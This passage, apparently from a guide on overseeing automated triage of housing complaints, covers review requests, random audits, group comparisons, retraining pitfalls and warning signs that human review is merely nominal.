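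This is a reason to add other checks, not to drop the right to ask. The tenant cannot control whether an auditor picks her letter, and no auditor could learn from it that her son uses his inhaler at night. The table also leaves out how a wrong decision affects her. As the ICO notes, the person often bears the consequences of a wrong automated decision, rather than the organisation that made it. At £35 an hour, a correction through review costs the body about £365, which seems cheap if it spares a child 19 weeks in a damp bedroom.

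If requests doubled, the effect would depend on who the extra people were:

| Who becomes twice as likely to ask | Reviews | Staff hours | Overturn rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 350 | 88 | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Only people with missed cases | 181 | 45 | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Only people whose cases are routine | 344 | 86 | 1.2% | 2.8% |

The overturn rate could therefore stay the same, nearly double or halve. A notice that shows people their summary should bring the body's results closer to the second row, because it gives people whose summary is missing a fact a reason to call. A general invitation to appeal may bring them closer to the first row.

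### Four checks and their weaknesses

**Random audit.** Staff read a random sample of routine cases without seeing the scores. In a sample of 500, they would expect to find about nine missed cases. That gives a miss rate of 1.8%, close to the true 1.7%, with a margin of about 1.2 percentage points either way. Across the whole queue, this means somewhere between about 55 and 255 missed cases. (With so few cases found, the usual formula is slightly off, and an exact method gives a range of roughly 0.8% to 3.4%.)

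An audit is the only one of these checks that can estimate the correction rate, but its estimate is imprecise. To halve the margin of error, the body would have to read 2,000 letters, which takes 167 hours. If auditors overlook three in ten missed cases, they will find six instead of nine and make the tool look better than it is. Having a second person read part of the sample would show how often auditors overlook cases.

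An audit also goes out of date. In Cook County's southern suburbs, Liu found that the overvaluation of cheaper homes shrank by nearly a fifth while every valuation stayed the same, because prices in cheaper neighbourhoods rose faster. Liu recommends timing audits by changes in the market instead of the calendar. Similarly, a housing complaint body might run an audit in the first cold month, when people writing about damp begin to mention illness more often.

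Extra checks on cases scoring just below the cut-off should find missed cases with less effort, because missed cases are probably more common there. But a body that relied on these checks alone would keep missing cases like the tenant's, which scored far below the cut-off because the summary left out the most important fact.

**Comparison across groups.** A low overall miss rate can hide a high one for people who write in a second language or dictate their complaint over the phone. Detecting such a gap takes a large sample. If triage misses 1.5% of routine cases in one group and 3% in another, the body would need to read about 1,500 letters from each group, or 250 hours of work, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It also may not know who belongs to which group, and asking about ethnicity or disability raises privacy questions. A small body could instead rewrite 50 letters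 in different styles, keeping the facts the same, and see whether the scores change. This is quicker, but it tests only the differences the testers thought to include.

**Feeding corrections back into the tool.** Four corrections a year are too few to train a classifier, and they come from people who were confident enough to ask for a review. A tool trained only on these corrections could get better at recognising similar complaints but not others.

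The correction may also train the tool to make a new mistake. If staff relabel the tenant's case as urgent and retrain the classifier on her original summary, which still doesn't mention asthma, it will learn that an ordinary damp complaint is urgent. The body should therefore correct the summary before using the case for training. It should also keep some audited cases out of the training data, since testing the tool on cases it has already seen would overstate its accuracy.

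### Signs that a review exists only on paper

Organisations' own accounts of their oversight are weak evidence. The ICO's assessment cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its output, and only 2% reported no oversight. But Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The survey covered AI users generally, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a body should check its records before assuming it follows its own policy.

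The number of review requests also depends on how organisations label their systems. Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported making automated decisions in 2024, and the ICO observes that many others call their systems "decision support". An organisation that wrongly uses that label may never tell people they can ask for a review, and will then record no requests.

Managers can look for the following warning signs, though most of them also have innocent explanations.

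| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can say how many people asked for a review | The route is new | Search call notes and emails for people who asked why nothing had happened |
| Reviews take less time than reading the file | The letters are short | Compare review times with page counts |
| Reviewers open the summary but not the letter | The summary quotes the whole letter | Look at the system's access records |
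| Answers arrive after the case would have reached the front of the queue | A few reviews were unusually complex | Compare the two dates for every review |
| Results change but cases don't move | Staff update the queue late | Follow 20 changed results to the day someone opened the case |
| Replies never mention a fact from the person's letter | Staff use a template for the opening | Read 20 replies beside the letters |
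| No review has ever changed a result | There have been few reviews, or triage is very accurate | Give reviewers cases that an audit has shown to be wrong |

In a small office, reviewers may change no results just by chance, so testing them with known mistakes is more informative. The body could take the nine missed cases from its audit, move the real complaints up the queue immediately, and put copies with the old ranking among the reviewers' ordinary work. Reviewers who normally correct 70% of missed cases would leave all nine unchanged in only about one of every 50,000 such tests.
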